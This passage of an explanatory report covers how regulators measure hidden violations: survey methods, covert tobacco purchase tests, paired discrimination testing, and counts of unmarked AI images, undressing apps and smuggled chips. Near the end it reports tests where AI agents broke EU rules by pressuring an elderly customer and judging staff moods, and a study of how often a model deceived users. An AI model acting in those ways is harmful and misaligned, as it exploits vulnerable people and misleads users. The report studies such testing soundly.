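If *p* = 0.7 and 34% answer "yes", π = (0.34 + 0.7 − 1) / (1.4 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.4 = 10%. The same formula corrects inspection results for missed violations and false alarms, here with a detection rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%. The regulator knows both rates exactly because it chose the cards.

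An individual "yes" reveals little, because in this example only about one in five people who answer "yes" work for an employer with the software. The cards that provide this protection also add noise, so the regulator needs a larger sample. The next table shows the trade-off when the true share is 10%.

| Share of cards with the first statement | Share answering "yes" | Chance that a "yes" comes from a firm with the software | Respondents needed, compared with a direct question |
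| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 42% | 14% | 68 times as many |
| 70% | 34% | 21% | 16 times as many |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | 6 times as many |
| 90% | 18% | 50% | 2.6 times as many |

With 1,000 respondents and 70% of cards, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, compared with 2 points for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. At 50% the method gives no information, because the expected answers are the same whatever the truth.

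The method also depends on people following the cards. Suppose 10% of respondents answer "no" whatever card they draw, because they don't trust the procedure. The share of "yes" answers falls from 34% to 30.6%, and the estimate falls from 10% to 1.5%. If 10% answer at random instead, perhaps because the instructions confused them, the estimate rises to 14%.

In 2005 Gerty Lensvelt-Mulders and colleagues combined six studies of randomised response that checked each person's answer against other records. On average, 38% of answers were wrong with randomised response and 49% with ordinary questions. Even with randomised response, a regulator that accepted the survey results as accurate would miss a large part of what it was trying to measure.

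Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro checked survey estimates against the official result of a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi. Direct questions substantially understated the vote against the measure, and randomised response came much closer. In 2018, Marc Höglinger and Ben Jann let more than 6,000 online participants play dice games in which they could cheat for money, then asked them whether they had. But none of the versions of randomised response they tried produced more honest answers than a direct question. One newer version also led a considerable number of people who had not cheated to give answers that counted as admissions.

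These tests asked people about their own conduct. Employees describing their employer's software have less to be ashamed of but may fear losing their jobs, so the error could be smaller or larger. A regulator could measure the error by including staff from companies where it has already confirmed the violation, without telling them why it chose them. If 80% of the relevant staff there work with the banned software and the survey estimates 50%, the estimate is about five-eighths of the true figure, at least among people whose employer has already been caught.

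## Covert purchase tests of tobacco shops

Surveys of insiders are inaccurate when people hide what they know. Regulators can instead check businesses that sell to the public by sending covert testers, who pose as ordinary customers. US states have done this in tobacco shops every year since the 1990s under the Synar programme, named after the congressman who sponsored the 1992 law behind it.

The Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), a federal health agency, oversees the programme. According to SAMHSA's *About the Synar Amendment and Program*, each state must ban tobacco sales to anyone under 21 (under 18 until December 2019), inspect a random sample of shops every year without warning, and keep the share that sell illegally at or below 20%. A state that fails can lose up to 10% of its federal grant for preventing and treating addiction, down from an earlier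 maximum of 40%. Because the target is a rate, every state has to measure its rate of illegal sales.

### From a list of shops to a rate

States that license tobacco retailers can use the licence register as their sampling frame. Other states combine administrative records with commercial directories. Nebraska writes to county and municipal clerks every January, merges their replies in February, draws the sample in March and sends out testers from April to September, according to Nebraska DHHS's *FFY 2024 Annual Synar Report*.

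The list must include at least 80% of the shops that sell tobacco and admit minors. SAMHSA's *Guide for a Synar Sampling Frame Coverage Study* (2006) explains how to check this. The state randomly picks 10 to 19 small areas that together contain 130 to 200 shops. Fieldworkers search every street in these areas without looking at the state's list and write down each shop they find. Staff then check which of those shops are on the list. If the fieldworkers find 150 shops and 129 of them are on the list, the list covers 86%. Capture-recapture uses the same calculation to estimate a list's detection rate.

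Gaps in the list of shops bias the survey result if unlisted shops sell to minors at a different rate from listed ones. In SAMHSA's example, the list covers 70% of shops, and 20% of listed shops and 35% of unlisted shops sell to minors. The survey result would be 20%, but the true rate is 24.5%. At the required 80% coverage, the true rate would be 23%. The fieldworkers count the unlisted shops but do not try to buy from them, so at 80% coverage a survey result of 20% is consistent with any true rate from 16%, if no unlisted shop sells to minors, to 36%, if they all do. The extremes are implausible, and a state could narrow the range by sending testers to the unlisted shops that the fieldworkers find.

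The state then draws shops at random, often within regions, and weights the results as the IRS does with tax returns. Federal rules say that the shops must be "not preselected on the basis of prior violations" (Code of Federal Regulations (2003)). Under SAMHSA's *Programmatic Requirements for the Synar Program*, inspectors must complete at least 90% of the planned visits, and the sample must be large enough to meet a precision rule based on a one-sided 95% confidence interval:

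upper limit = estimated rate + 1.645 × standard error

The upper limit can be at most about 3 points above the estimate. The lower limit doesn't matter, because the government worries only that the true rate is higher than the reported one. For a rate near 20% in a large state, a simple random sample needs about 480 visits. Lower rates need fewer. In North Dakota's survey for fiscal 2026, testers managed to buy tobacco in 32 of 373 attempts, or 8.6%, with an upper limit of about 11% (North Dakota HHS, 2025).

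A shop fails a covert purchase test if the clerk agrees to the sale. In fiscal 1999, testers in 39 states took the tobacco away, while those in the other 12 (counting Washington, DC, as a state) left without it after the clerk accepted payment, according to GAO's *Synar Amendment Implementation* (2001). Both methods produce almost no false alarms, because selling to someone under age is itself the violation. Most errors are therefore missed violations.

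### What a single visit misses

A shop that refuses one tester may sell to the next. *May I Buy a Pack of Marlboros, Please?* (Lee, Gregory and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 47 studies of covert purchase tests. In one of them, testers visited shops in three Colorado counties twice, about three weeks apart. On the first visit 16.8% of shops sold, and on the second 15.7%, but 25.3% sold on at least one of the two.

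If all three figures describe the same shops, 7.2% sold on both visits (16.8 + 15.7 − 25.3). Treating the visits as two overlapping lists gives an estimate of 16.8 × 15.7 / 7.2, or about 37% of shops that sometimes sell to minors. That is probably an underestimate, because some shops sell much more readily than others. If so, a single visit would detect fewer than half of the shops that sometimes break the law.

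The Synar rate still correctly measures how likely a teenager is to be able to buy tobacco in a randomly chosen shop. A regulator has to decide in advance whether it wants to know the share of attempts that succeed or the share of sellers that ever break the rule, because here the share of sellers is at least twice as high.

### The fall since the 1990s, and the jump after 2018

The national average, weighted by state population, fell from 40.1% in fiscal 1997 to a low of 8.5% in 2011, then rose to 9.6% in 2018, the latest year in SAMHSA's *Evidence of the Synar Program's Success*. In a separate survey of students, the share of smokers under 18 who said they usually bought their own cigarettes in a shop or petrol station also fell, from 38.7% in 1995 to 14% in 2011.

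Later state figures are mostly higher. Maryland reported 19.3% for fiscal 2025 (State of Maryland (2025)), and Indiana reported 10.5% for 2025, down from 14.5% the year before (Prevention Insights' *Tobacco product sales to underage Hoosiers hit 12-year low in 2025* (2026)). But the testers have changed too. California's rate rose from 5.4% in 2018 to 17.9% in 2019, according to the California Department of Public Health's *2025 California Synar Tobacco Purchase Survey* (2025). The testers were 15 or 16 years old in 2018 and 18 to 20 in 2019, while the state's age limit was 21 in both years.

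The California rate reached 27.7% in 2022 and fell to 14.2% by 2025. Part of that fall may be because the state added 16- and 17-year-olds to the testers in 2024. The drop from 18.9% in 2024 to 14.2% in 2025 is better evidence that shops improved, because both surveys used testers aged 16 to 20.

### Federal checks that look like the same thing

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also pays for underage purchase attempts in tobacco shops. Newman (2026), in *Michigan sells nicotine to underage buyers at one of nation's highest rates*, analysed the FDA's records for October 2025 to September 2026. Clerks sold to the underage buyer in 12.8% of checks nationally and 28.8% of checks in Michigan (857 of 2,974).

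The title uses a share of checks to make a claim about a state's shops, which the data can't support. According to FDA's *A Strategic Partnership*, these checks exist to enforce the law, and contractors need not visit a representative sample. States may use FDA checks in their Synar surveys only if the inspectors went to the shops the survey had drawn at random.

Inspections are spread unevenly across tobacco shops. *Using place-based characteristics to inform FDA tobacco sales inspections* (Dai, Henriksen and colleagues, 2021) found that 44.3% of zip codes with a tobacco shop had no underage-sale check in 2017, although these zip codes had nine shops each on average. *FDA Could Take Stronger Enforcement Action Against Tobacco Retailers*, a review by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that from 2010 to 2019 the FDA almost always returned within 12 months to shops where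 it had found a violation.

Return visits can raise or lower the failure rate. Suppose 10% of shops sell to minors and inspectors check 200 at random, and 20 fail. If inspectors revisit those 20 and all of them sell again, the failure rate is 40 out of 220, or 18%. If the warning has worked and none of them sells, it is 20 out of 220, or 9%. Michigan may well have a serious problem, but we can't tell from its FDA rate alone how its shops compare with those in other states.

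### How much the tester's behaviour matters

The most common objection to Synar tests is that they are unrealistic. Under the standard procedure, a plainly dressed, non-smoking teenager who is a stranger to the shop asks for cigarettes, tells the truth about their age and carries no identity card. Real underage smokers may differ on any of these points. Lee and colleagues collected experiments that changed one or more of them. The last column of the table applies their results to a case where 10% of standard tests end in a sale.

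| Change to the test | Effect on sales | A 10% rate would become about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester is already a familiar customer | Odds 5.5 times as high | 38% |
| Real young smokers, behaving as they normally do | Odds 5.7 times as high | 39% |
| Tester quickly flashes a real identity card | Odds 3.8 times as high | 30% |
| Tester shows a real identity card if asked | Nearly a third more sales | 13% |
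| Tester claims to be 18 | No clear effect in two studies; odds 4.2 times as high in a third | 10% or 32% |

Critics most often mention lying about age, but its effect is the least certain. Familiarity with the clerk matters more. In the experiment on familiarity, testers bought sweets or soft drinks from the same clerk four times over about a week before asking for cigarettes. The result for real smokers is imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.5 to 22, which would raise a 10% sale rate to anywhere from 14% to 71%. Most of the experiments are also more than 20 years old, from when clerks checked ID less often.

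The best evidence is for the effect of the tester's age. All 11 studies that Lee and colleagues considered well controlled found that older testers bought tobacco more easily. GAO reports that in Tennessee, testers aged 14 and 15 succeeded 16% of the time and those aged 16 and 17 succeeded 51% of the time. At those rates, the measured sales rate for the same shops would be 23% if the younger group made 80% of the visits, and 44% if it made 20%.

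Programmes had adopted the cautious procedure partly for fear of entrapment, inducing someone to commit an offence they otherwise would not have. Lee and colleagues argue that this fear is mostly unfounded, because a tester who asks for cigarettes only gives the seller an opportunity to break the law.

### Wary clerks, unlisted sellers and states with money at stake

Lee and colleagues point out that an adult chaperone or an unmarked police car could reveal the test to clerks, but they found no study of how often this happens. If clerks spotted a quarter of testers and refused all of them, a true rate of 13% would appear as 10%. This error is modest compared with the effect of age, though clerks in small towns may spot far more than a quarter of testers.

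Informal sellers are harder to assess because they may not be on any list. GAO found that people in some rural areas and Midwestern states sold tobacco from their homes, which are unlisted. For fiscal 1998, 40 states told SAMHSA that they did not know how accurate their lists were, and New Mexico estimated that its list was about 36% accurate. The later coverage studies, done partly in response to GAO's criticism, find unlisted shops, but a fieldworker walking down a street would probably miss someone selling from home.

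States also had a financial reason to report low rates, and SAMHSA relied largely on the states' own checks of the data. In fiscal 1999, 43 states used 14- and 15-year-old testers, and in 16 of them these testers made more than half of the visits. Officials in Tennessee and Texas said they had used whichever teenagers were willing. SAMHSA also approved four states' rates that included inspections by testers of unknown age. Removing those inspections raised Kansas's rate from 35% to 39.8% and Louisiana's from 39% to 43.4%, but both states would still have met their targets.

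GAO did not show that any state had cheated. A state could lower its rate by 20 points without cheating, through its choice of testers. California's recent surveys found rates far above its old ones, which suggests that states do not always act on the incentive to keep rates low. That incentive was also weaker in those years, because SAMHSA did not penalise states for high rates after the age change and the pandemic.

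A regulator designing its own covert test should therefore set the testers' age, appearance and script centrally, and give the inspections to people who don't lose money if the rate is high. Testers should resemble real customers if the regulator wants to measure the true level, and it should use the same kind of tester every year if it wants to measure the trend. When it has to change the procedure, it can spend a year sending the old kind of tester to a random half of the sample and the new kind to the other half, then use the ratio between the two results to link the old series to the new one. Repeat visits to some shops would show how much a single visit misses.

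### Two testers and one landlord

Testers' traits distort tobacco surveys in other ways too. In five of six controlled studies, clerks were more likely to sell to Black teenagers than to white ones. Paired testing is designed to measure this kind of difference.

A Black applicant who is told that a flat has gone cannot tell from that answer alone whether the landlord is discriminating, and neither can a white applicant who is offered a viewing. But if the two have matching incomes, jobs and requirements and contact the same landlord about the same advertisement, comparing the landlord's answers can reveal unequal treatment.

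Margery Austin Turner and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organisation, ran more than 8,000 such tests in 28 metropolitan areas for *Housing Discrimination Against Racial and Ethnic Minorities 2012*, which the US housing department published in 2013. Agents told Black renters of 11.4% fewer available homes than their white partners and showed them 4.2% fewer. For Black homebuyers, the gaps were 17.0% and 17.7%. Agents rarely refused to meet minority applicants, so individual testers would seldom have noticed anything wrong.

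Not every difference is discrimination. An agent may forget a listing, or let a flat between the two visits. To separate the two causes, let *d* be the share of landlords who treat the Black tester worse because of race, and let *c* be the chance that, at any other landlord, luck favours the white tester. If luck is equally likely to favour the Black tester, then

white tester does better = *d* + (1 − *d*)*c*

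Black tester does better = (1 − *d*)*c*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *d*. If the white tester does better in 30 of 100 pairs and the Black tester in 20, the estimate is 10%, not 30%. Discrimination against white testers would make this estimate too low, so researchers treat it as cautious. Randomly choosing who goes first keeps luck balanced between the testers.

The 10-point gap might be due to chance. The test statistic is the gap in the number of pairs divided by the square root of the number of unequal pairs, and a value above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. Here it is 10 / √50 = 1.4, which is not significant. With 1,000 pairs and the same proportions, it is 100 / √500 = 4.5, which is. Even then, the regulator knows only roughly how common discrimination is, and would have to test the same landlords again to find out which of the 300 who favoured the white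 tester were discriminating.

Paired testing should work better on software than on landlords, because two applications can be identical except for one field, while no two people match perfectly. A tester can also submit thousands of applications. If a program always gives the same file the same score, *c* is zero and one pair is enough to show that the changed field affects the score. If its answers vary, as a chatbot's do, the tester can measure *c* directly by submitting the same file repeatedly.

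A test that changes only the name, though, would miss software that penalises applicants from certain postcodes. Employers' systems may reject duplicate or invented applicants, and a recruiter may review the score before replying. An unequal score may also be lawful. In New York, paired testing would reveal biased hiring software, but not whether the employer had skipped the audit the city requires.

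### When a covert test gives a credible rate

Covert tests work only on services that strangers can use. Anyone can walk into a tobacco shop, but emotion-recognition software in a call centre analyses only the people who work there, so a tester would have to get a job at the call centre. The authority also needs the legal power to buy under a false identity.

Covert tests also require that the violation show in the response. An illegal sale shows in a single response. Paired testing extends the method to unequal treatment, which shows only when two responses are compared. But an AI system whose developer never did a required risk assessment may answer exactly like one whose developer did, in which case a covert test would miss the violation.

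Finally, somebody must be able to list the sellers. If a state's list covers less than 80% of its shops, SAMHSA lets it sample areas instead, so inspectors go to randomly chosen neighbourhoods and find the shops there. A regulator can't sample the internet by area. To test AI products, such as apps that undress people in photographs, it has to build its list from search results, app stores and advertisements, and the rate it finds applies only to products that can be found that way.

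## Existing counts of AI violations: missing labels, undressing apps and smuggled chips

Most people who have tried to count AI violations searched for a phrase such as "AI image generation" or "undress", tested what came up and counted the failures. Smuggled chips don't turn up in a search, so analysts have put together a total from press reports and court cases.

### Fifty image generators, tested before the rules applied

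*Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) tested whether popular image generators mark their output as artificial. A journal later published it as *Missing the Mark* (2026).

The study set out to sample 50 of the most used systems. Ten came from a Google search for "AI image generation", limited to companies that run their own models and let Europeans try them free. Another 30 were the top 15 results on Google and the top 15 in Apple's App Store, mostly services built on somebody else's model. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Five were the most downloaded image models with a built-in test page, and five were trending apps.

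The researchers asked each system for at least two images, one of a PhD student and one an obvious deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused to draw Trump, they asked for a fake flood in Maastricht. They then checked the images for a visible label and for a machine-readable mark, which is information in the file or an invisible pattern in the pixels that software can detect.

| Kind of system | Tested | With a machine-readable mark | Of these, in some images only | With an automatic visible label |
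| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Service that discloses whose model it uses | 15 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Service that does not disclose its model | 15 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 5 | 4 |

Rijsbosch and colleagues did not present their figure of 19 out of 50, or 38%, as a compliance rate, because the EU's marking duty had not yet begun. But their method avoids the worst problem with the New York hiring study. The duty covers nearly every provider of an image generator on the EU market, including open-source ones, so a missing mark is unlikely to mean that the rule does not apply.

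The 38% figure is generous. Six of the 19 systems relied only on metadata, which is text stored in the image file that anyone can delete and social networks often strip automatically. The AI Act requires marks to be robust as far as technically feasible, and the researchers doubt that metadata meets that standard. Excluding those six and the five systems that marked only some images leaves 8 of the 50, or 16%. The implied failure rate is therefore between 62% and 84%, depending on how many of those 11 systems count as compliant.

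The researchers may also have missed some marks. They could detect only two kinds of invisible watermark, so a company that keeps its detector private would have appeared to use none. Six of the eight systems with invisible watermarks had not mentioned them anywhere, and the researchers found those six only because the systems used an open-source watermarking library that comes with a detector. Missing such marks matters less under the Act than it did for the study, because the Act requires marks that others can detect.

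The 50 systems are also not a random sample. They ranked highest in a search, and nobody knows how the thousands below them behave. Eight of the ten companies with their own models marked their output, and they probably produce far more pictures than the small apps, so the share of AI images with a mark was probably higher than the 38% of systems that added one.

The count of visible labels is a much less accurate measure of compliance. Four systems added a visible label automatically, and five more did so only in the free version or if the user chose it. But the Act requires visible labels only on deepfakes, and the duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation using the system. Rijsbosch and colleagues treated the companies behind most of the apps as deployers too. People who make deepfakes in a purely private capacity are exempt, so a missing label may not be a violation.

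### After the labelling duties began

All these duties now apply. The grace period for marking output from generators already on the market before August 2026 ended on 2 December. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, the 2026 amendment to the Act left the other transparency duties unchanged, so the deepfake duty has applied since August. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine for unmarked output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

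Rerunning the 50-system test now would come close to measuring noncompliance, at least among systems that rank high in a search, and the researchers have published their detection software. The Maastricht group's next study, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), instead examined what happens to AI content once it reaches Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube.

In a September 2026 test, 15 of 17 images and videos made with ten widely used AI tools carried a machine-readable signal. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. That was probably still lawful in September if the system was already on the market in August. The increase from 38% may not mean much improvement, because all ten tools were well known, and eight of the ten big companies had already marked their images in 2025.

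They then posted the files from empty accounts and waited 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%.

| Platform | Uploads labelled |
| --- | --- |
| Instagram | 14 of 17 |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 |
| X | 7 of 17 |

Some platforms did not recognise content from a rival's tool even though the file carried a standard signal. Most of the signals were also missing from the copies that the researchers downloaded again, so the next platform has less to detect if a user reposts one.

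For the other half of the study, the team collected 10,722 recent posts by searching for 20 keywords, such as "flood", "war" and "deepfake". Three of the researchers then classified a random 500 of them by eye. Only 33% of the posts they identified as deepfakes had been labelled by the platform. The median deepfake had 160,000 views.

The other 67% are not violations, because EU law does not require platforms outright to label deepfakes. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and lists labelling as one way to do it. The researchers also admit that their classification was uncertain. After correcting for chance, two people judging the same post agreed only moderately to substantially. They called a post artificial only if they saw clear signs that it was, so they would have missed the most convincing deepfakes,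 and nobody knows whether platforms label those more or less often than crude ones.

The count closest to a noncompliance rate concerns detection tools. A California law that took effect on 2 August requires AI providers to offer the public a tool for checking whether content came from their system, if the system is accessible in the state and has at least a million monthly users worldwide. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* describes a census of 13 companies above that size, which the publication carried out with WITNESS, a human rights group. Seven appeared to have no such tool. Only one of the other six companies' tools recognised every image from that company's own generator.

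Seven out of 13 is a reasonable estimate of noncompliance among the companies Indicator chose, because the rule has a numerical threshold and a missing public tool is easy to see. But Indicator estimated the companies' size from web traffic, and it calls the number of providers the two laws cover "a little fuzzy". Its census also mixed very large companies with specialists in avatars and music. I would not apply the 54% rate to other companies.

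### Undressing apps and websites

Most counts of software that undresses people in photographs come from journalists and campaigners. In July 2025 Indicator reported on 85 such websites, which together drew about 18.5 million visitors a month. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, some in both. Its staff had searched for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of clothed women. Apple then said it had removed 28 apps, and Google suspended some.

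Such a count is a minimum if every listed app does what the testers reported. A search finds apps advertised in the searcher's words and language, in the searcher's country, on that day. It misses an app marketed as a photo editor or a bot that people share through private messages. If a second team searched with different terms, the overlap between the two lists would give a rough estimate of how many apps and bots both had missed.

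Publishing the count also changes the market being counted. After Apple removed 28 apps, their developers had a reason to come back under blander names. If a second search found 20 apps instead of 47, the market might have shrunk, or the remaining sellers might have stopped using the word "undress". To find out which, testers would also have to try a random sample of ordinary photo editors.

The number of apps is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In January 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, another campaign group, studied Grok, the chatbot built into X. From a random sample of 20,000 images, it estimated that about 3 million of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok had produced in 11 days were sexualised. Not all of those showed a real person who had not agreed to it, but a search for undressing apps would have missed Grok entirely.

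The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 covers both kinds of system. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that generate, without explicit consent, realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexual activity. Jarovsky explains that a provider breaks the rule if its system is intended to make such images. A provider also breaks it if the system lacks adequate safeguards and such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

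Before that date, an app in one of these counts may have broken the store's rules or a national law, but not this ban. A regulator can now treat a list of such apps as a list of suspects. The regulator should search from inside the EU, because the ban covers systems on the EU market, and should include general image generators as well as apps that advertise undressing.

The tests are harder to interpret. The resulting image is lawful if testers upload a picture of an AI-generated woman, because she is not an identifiable person, or of a colleague who has consented. The image still shows what the system can do, which is good evidence about an app whose only purpose is undressing people. For a general image generator, the regulator must also show that the safeguards were inadequate, and one success in a hundred attempts may not be enough. Testers can't check compliance with the ban on child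 abuse material this way, because making the test image would generally be a crime.

Whether a user broke the rule depends on their purpose and on whether the person in the picture consented, and an app store search shows neither. So a regulator could count the unlawful apps fairly well and still have no idea how many people use them unlawfully.

### Chips smuggled to China

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

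Much of the public evidence came from reporters who had talked to sellers. The New York Times described a $103 million deal for servers with more than 2,000 chips, or about $50,000 a chip. The Information reported on eight smuggling networks with deals of more than $100 million each. At $50,000 a chip, one such deal per network comes to about 16,000 chips, which is a minimum only if the sellers told the truth.

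To estimate the total from a reported minimum, an analyst has to guess how many networks the reporters missed and how many chips each one sells. The uncertainty in these guesses multiplies. In an invented example, there are 8 to 40 networks, each making 1 to 5 deals a year of 1,000 to 2,000 chips. The total could then be anywhere from 8,000 to 400,000 chips a year, a fiftyfold range, although no single guess spans more than a factor of five.

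Multiplying all the lowest values together exaggerates the uncertainty, because the three guesses are unlikely to be too high or too low at the same time. If they are independent, an analyst can combine the ranges on a logarithmic scale, where the widths add like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

√( (ln 5)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 2)² ) ≈ 2.4

Since e^2.4 is about 11, the combined range is elevenfold, from roughly 17,000 to 190,000. But independence is a strong assumption. If smuggling is easier than the analyst thinks, there are probably more networks and each one sells more often.

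The top of Grunewald and Fist's own range is at least thirty times the bottom, if "several hundred thousand" means 300,000 or more. The range supports the claim that smuggling involves more than a few suitcases of chips, but it can't show whether smuggling rose or fell from one year to the next, because even a doubling would fit inside it.

Nvidia, which makes most of these chips, disputed the premise. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", and pointed out how large and heavy the newest systems are. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made a similar argument that June and added that anyone could visit a data centre and count the racks.

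A two-tonne server rack won't fit in a suitcase, but smugglers can ship one under false papers. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its export rules. At $50,000 each, that is about 20,000 chips. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was a losing proposition, because it supports only authorised ones. That gives buyers a reason to hesitate, but it is not an estimate of how many chips were smuggled.

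In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a case over at least $160 million of chips that a network had exported or tried to export. At about $50,000 each, that is about 3,200 chips, or 2% of the median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. The case and the estimate cover different periods, so 2% is not a detection rate, but it shows how little of the smuggling an enforcement count would capture if the estimate is roughly right.

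Sacks's suggestion would produce a better estimate. Inspectors could draw a random sample of exported servers from the sales records of Nvidia and the server makers, then visit the buyers and ask to see the machines. If 20 of 400 were missing, the estimated share diverted would be 5%, give or take 2 points. The inspectors would have to check serial numbers, because a buyer could show them other machines, and they would need the buyers' governments to let them in.

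### When AI agents fail a test

In 2026 some news reports said that AI agents broke the EU's outright bans 80% of the time, a much more alarming figure. It comes from *No frontier model has acceptable levels of compliance* (2026), published by the Aithos Foundation, a Dutch non-profit. The figure is a failure rate in designed tests, not the share of AI systems that break the law.

Aithos wrote ten scenarios, each about a different provision of the AI Act or the EU's data protection law. In one, an AI customer service agent told to sell upgrades to everybody meets a confused elderly customer. In another, a manager asks for an overview of how engaged the staff are, based on their messages. A second AI system plays the user and the software around the agent. Three AI judges decide whether the agent broke the rule. Human reviewers agreed with the judges 96.7% of the time and corrected them where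 necessary.

Aithos ran more than 3,000 simulations with 12 models. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, obeyed the law in 54% of its runs and the worst in 7%. In the scenarios about banned practices, the models broke the rule in 80% of runs. Aithos's research director, Daan Henselmans, told Chandler (2026, *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows*) that no model ever refused to pressure the elderly customer or to assess the employees' moods.

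These findings show that somebody who deploys one of the models without further safeguards can't count on it to refuse an unlawful instruction. But the agents could complete their tasks only by breaking a rule, and nobody had told them to obey the law. The simulated user had instructions to overcome their resistance and could read their private reasoning. Aithos warns that the rates don't carry over to real use.

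The 80% is also an average over scenarios that Aithos chose. Adding an equal number of runs on requests that every model refuses would halve it to 40% without any change in the models. And some of the failures may not be violations. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban on emotion recognition at work to systems that use biometric data, such as faces and voices, so an agent that judges moods from e-mails may not break it.

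To get from a failure rate to the share of deployed systems that break a rule, one also needs to know how many of them ever face the situation:

share of systems that break the rule = share that meet the situation × chance of breaking the rule there

Here is the result for a hypothetical 10,000 deployed agents that each meet the situation once at most.

| Share of agents that meet the situation | Violators if 80% fail | Violators if 5% fail |
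| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 8 | 0.5 |
| 2% | 160 | 10 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 100 |

Nobody has measured the first column, which matters as much as the failure rate. A low failure rate isn't reassuring by itself, because an agent that meets the situation 100 times, with an independent 5% chance of failing each time, has a 99% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

### What a test result can support

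A failure rate depends on how the testers built the test, even when it is used to measure the models themselves. Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *ASSERT*, a Microsoft paper. They ran 120 simulated conversations with GPT-5.5, each designed to tempt it into deceiving the user, and had an AI judge decide whether it had. In their standard version of the test, 82% of the conversations were free of deception.

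They then repeated the whole test with the same settings, and the share of conversations judged free of deception varied between 82% and 87%, which is ordinary chance variation. Next, they changed one thing at a time. Using a different model to play the user raised the share above 90%, and so did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous deception. Different judges reading the same 120 conversations gave shares from 80% to 95%, so the measured rate of deception ranged from 5% to 20%. Two of the judges gave similar shares, 82% and 80%, but they agreed on only 10 of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

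The ranking of the models changed as well. The table shows the percentage of conversations without deception.

| Model under test | GPT-5.5 as judge | Claude Opus 4.7 as judge | Grok 4.3 as judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 80 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64 | 97 | 99 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 67 | 97 |

Claude Opus 4.7 is well behind GPT-5.5 in the first column and well ahead in the second. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that a difference between two systems deserves little confidence unless it is large compared with the shifts that other reasonable test designs would cause. They also say that a reported rate describes the set of conversations that the particular test produces. A regulator can use such a rate to compare models on the same test, or to check whether a new version has got worse.

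By that standard, Aithos's tests probably show that some models resist unlawful requests better than others. The gap between 54% and 7% is large, and the human review makes the choice of judge less important than it was at Microsoft. I would ignore the order of the bottom three models, which scored 10%, 9% and 7%.

The missing column must come from a random sample of real use. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that auditors should keep monitoring AI systems after release, partly because tests before release cannot anticipate how people will use them. For the emotion scenario, an auditor could count how many sampled requests from a company's managers ask about staff mood. If one request in 10,000 does and the agents comply with all of them, as they did in Aithos's tests, a company whose managers send 50,000 requests a year would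 have about five such cases.

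## Prohibited AI inside organisations: a design for the European Union

A random sample of one company's requests shows what happens inside that company. A regulator would have to sample companies to learn how many use banned AI, and no European authority appears to have done that yet. Violations are hardest to measure when they happen entirely inside an organisation, such as when a call centre analyses its agents' voices for signs of irritation.

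### What Article 5 bans, and who enforces it

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the eight original bans in Article 5. They cover AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions, AI that exploits weaknesses such as age or poverty, social scoring, and predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime. They also cover building face databases by scraping photographs indiscriminately, recognising emotions at work or in education, inferring traits such as religion from biometric data, and most live facial recognition by police in public places. As of this month, Article 5 also bans undressing apps.

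Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal traits and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. An inspector who finds a score in a database must therefore find out how the organisation uses it. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The ban on emotion recognition at work also depends on use. A call centre breaks it by analysing its staff's voices for emotion, but may analyse its customers' voices under the conditions the Act sets for high-risk uses. Systems that serve medical or safety purposes are exempt from the ban.

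National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, enforce most of these bans. The Commission's AI Office has sole charge of systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, this authority covers the providers of such systems but not most of the organisations that use them. If a call centre misuses a model developer's own product, the AI Office supervises the developer and a national authority supervises the call centre, so both bodies could report the same case.

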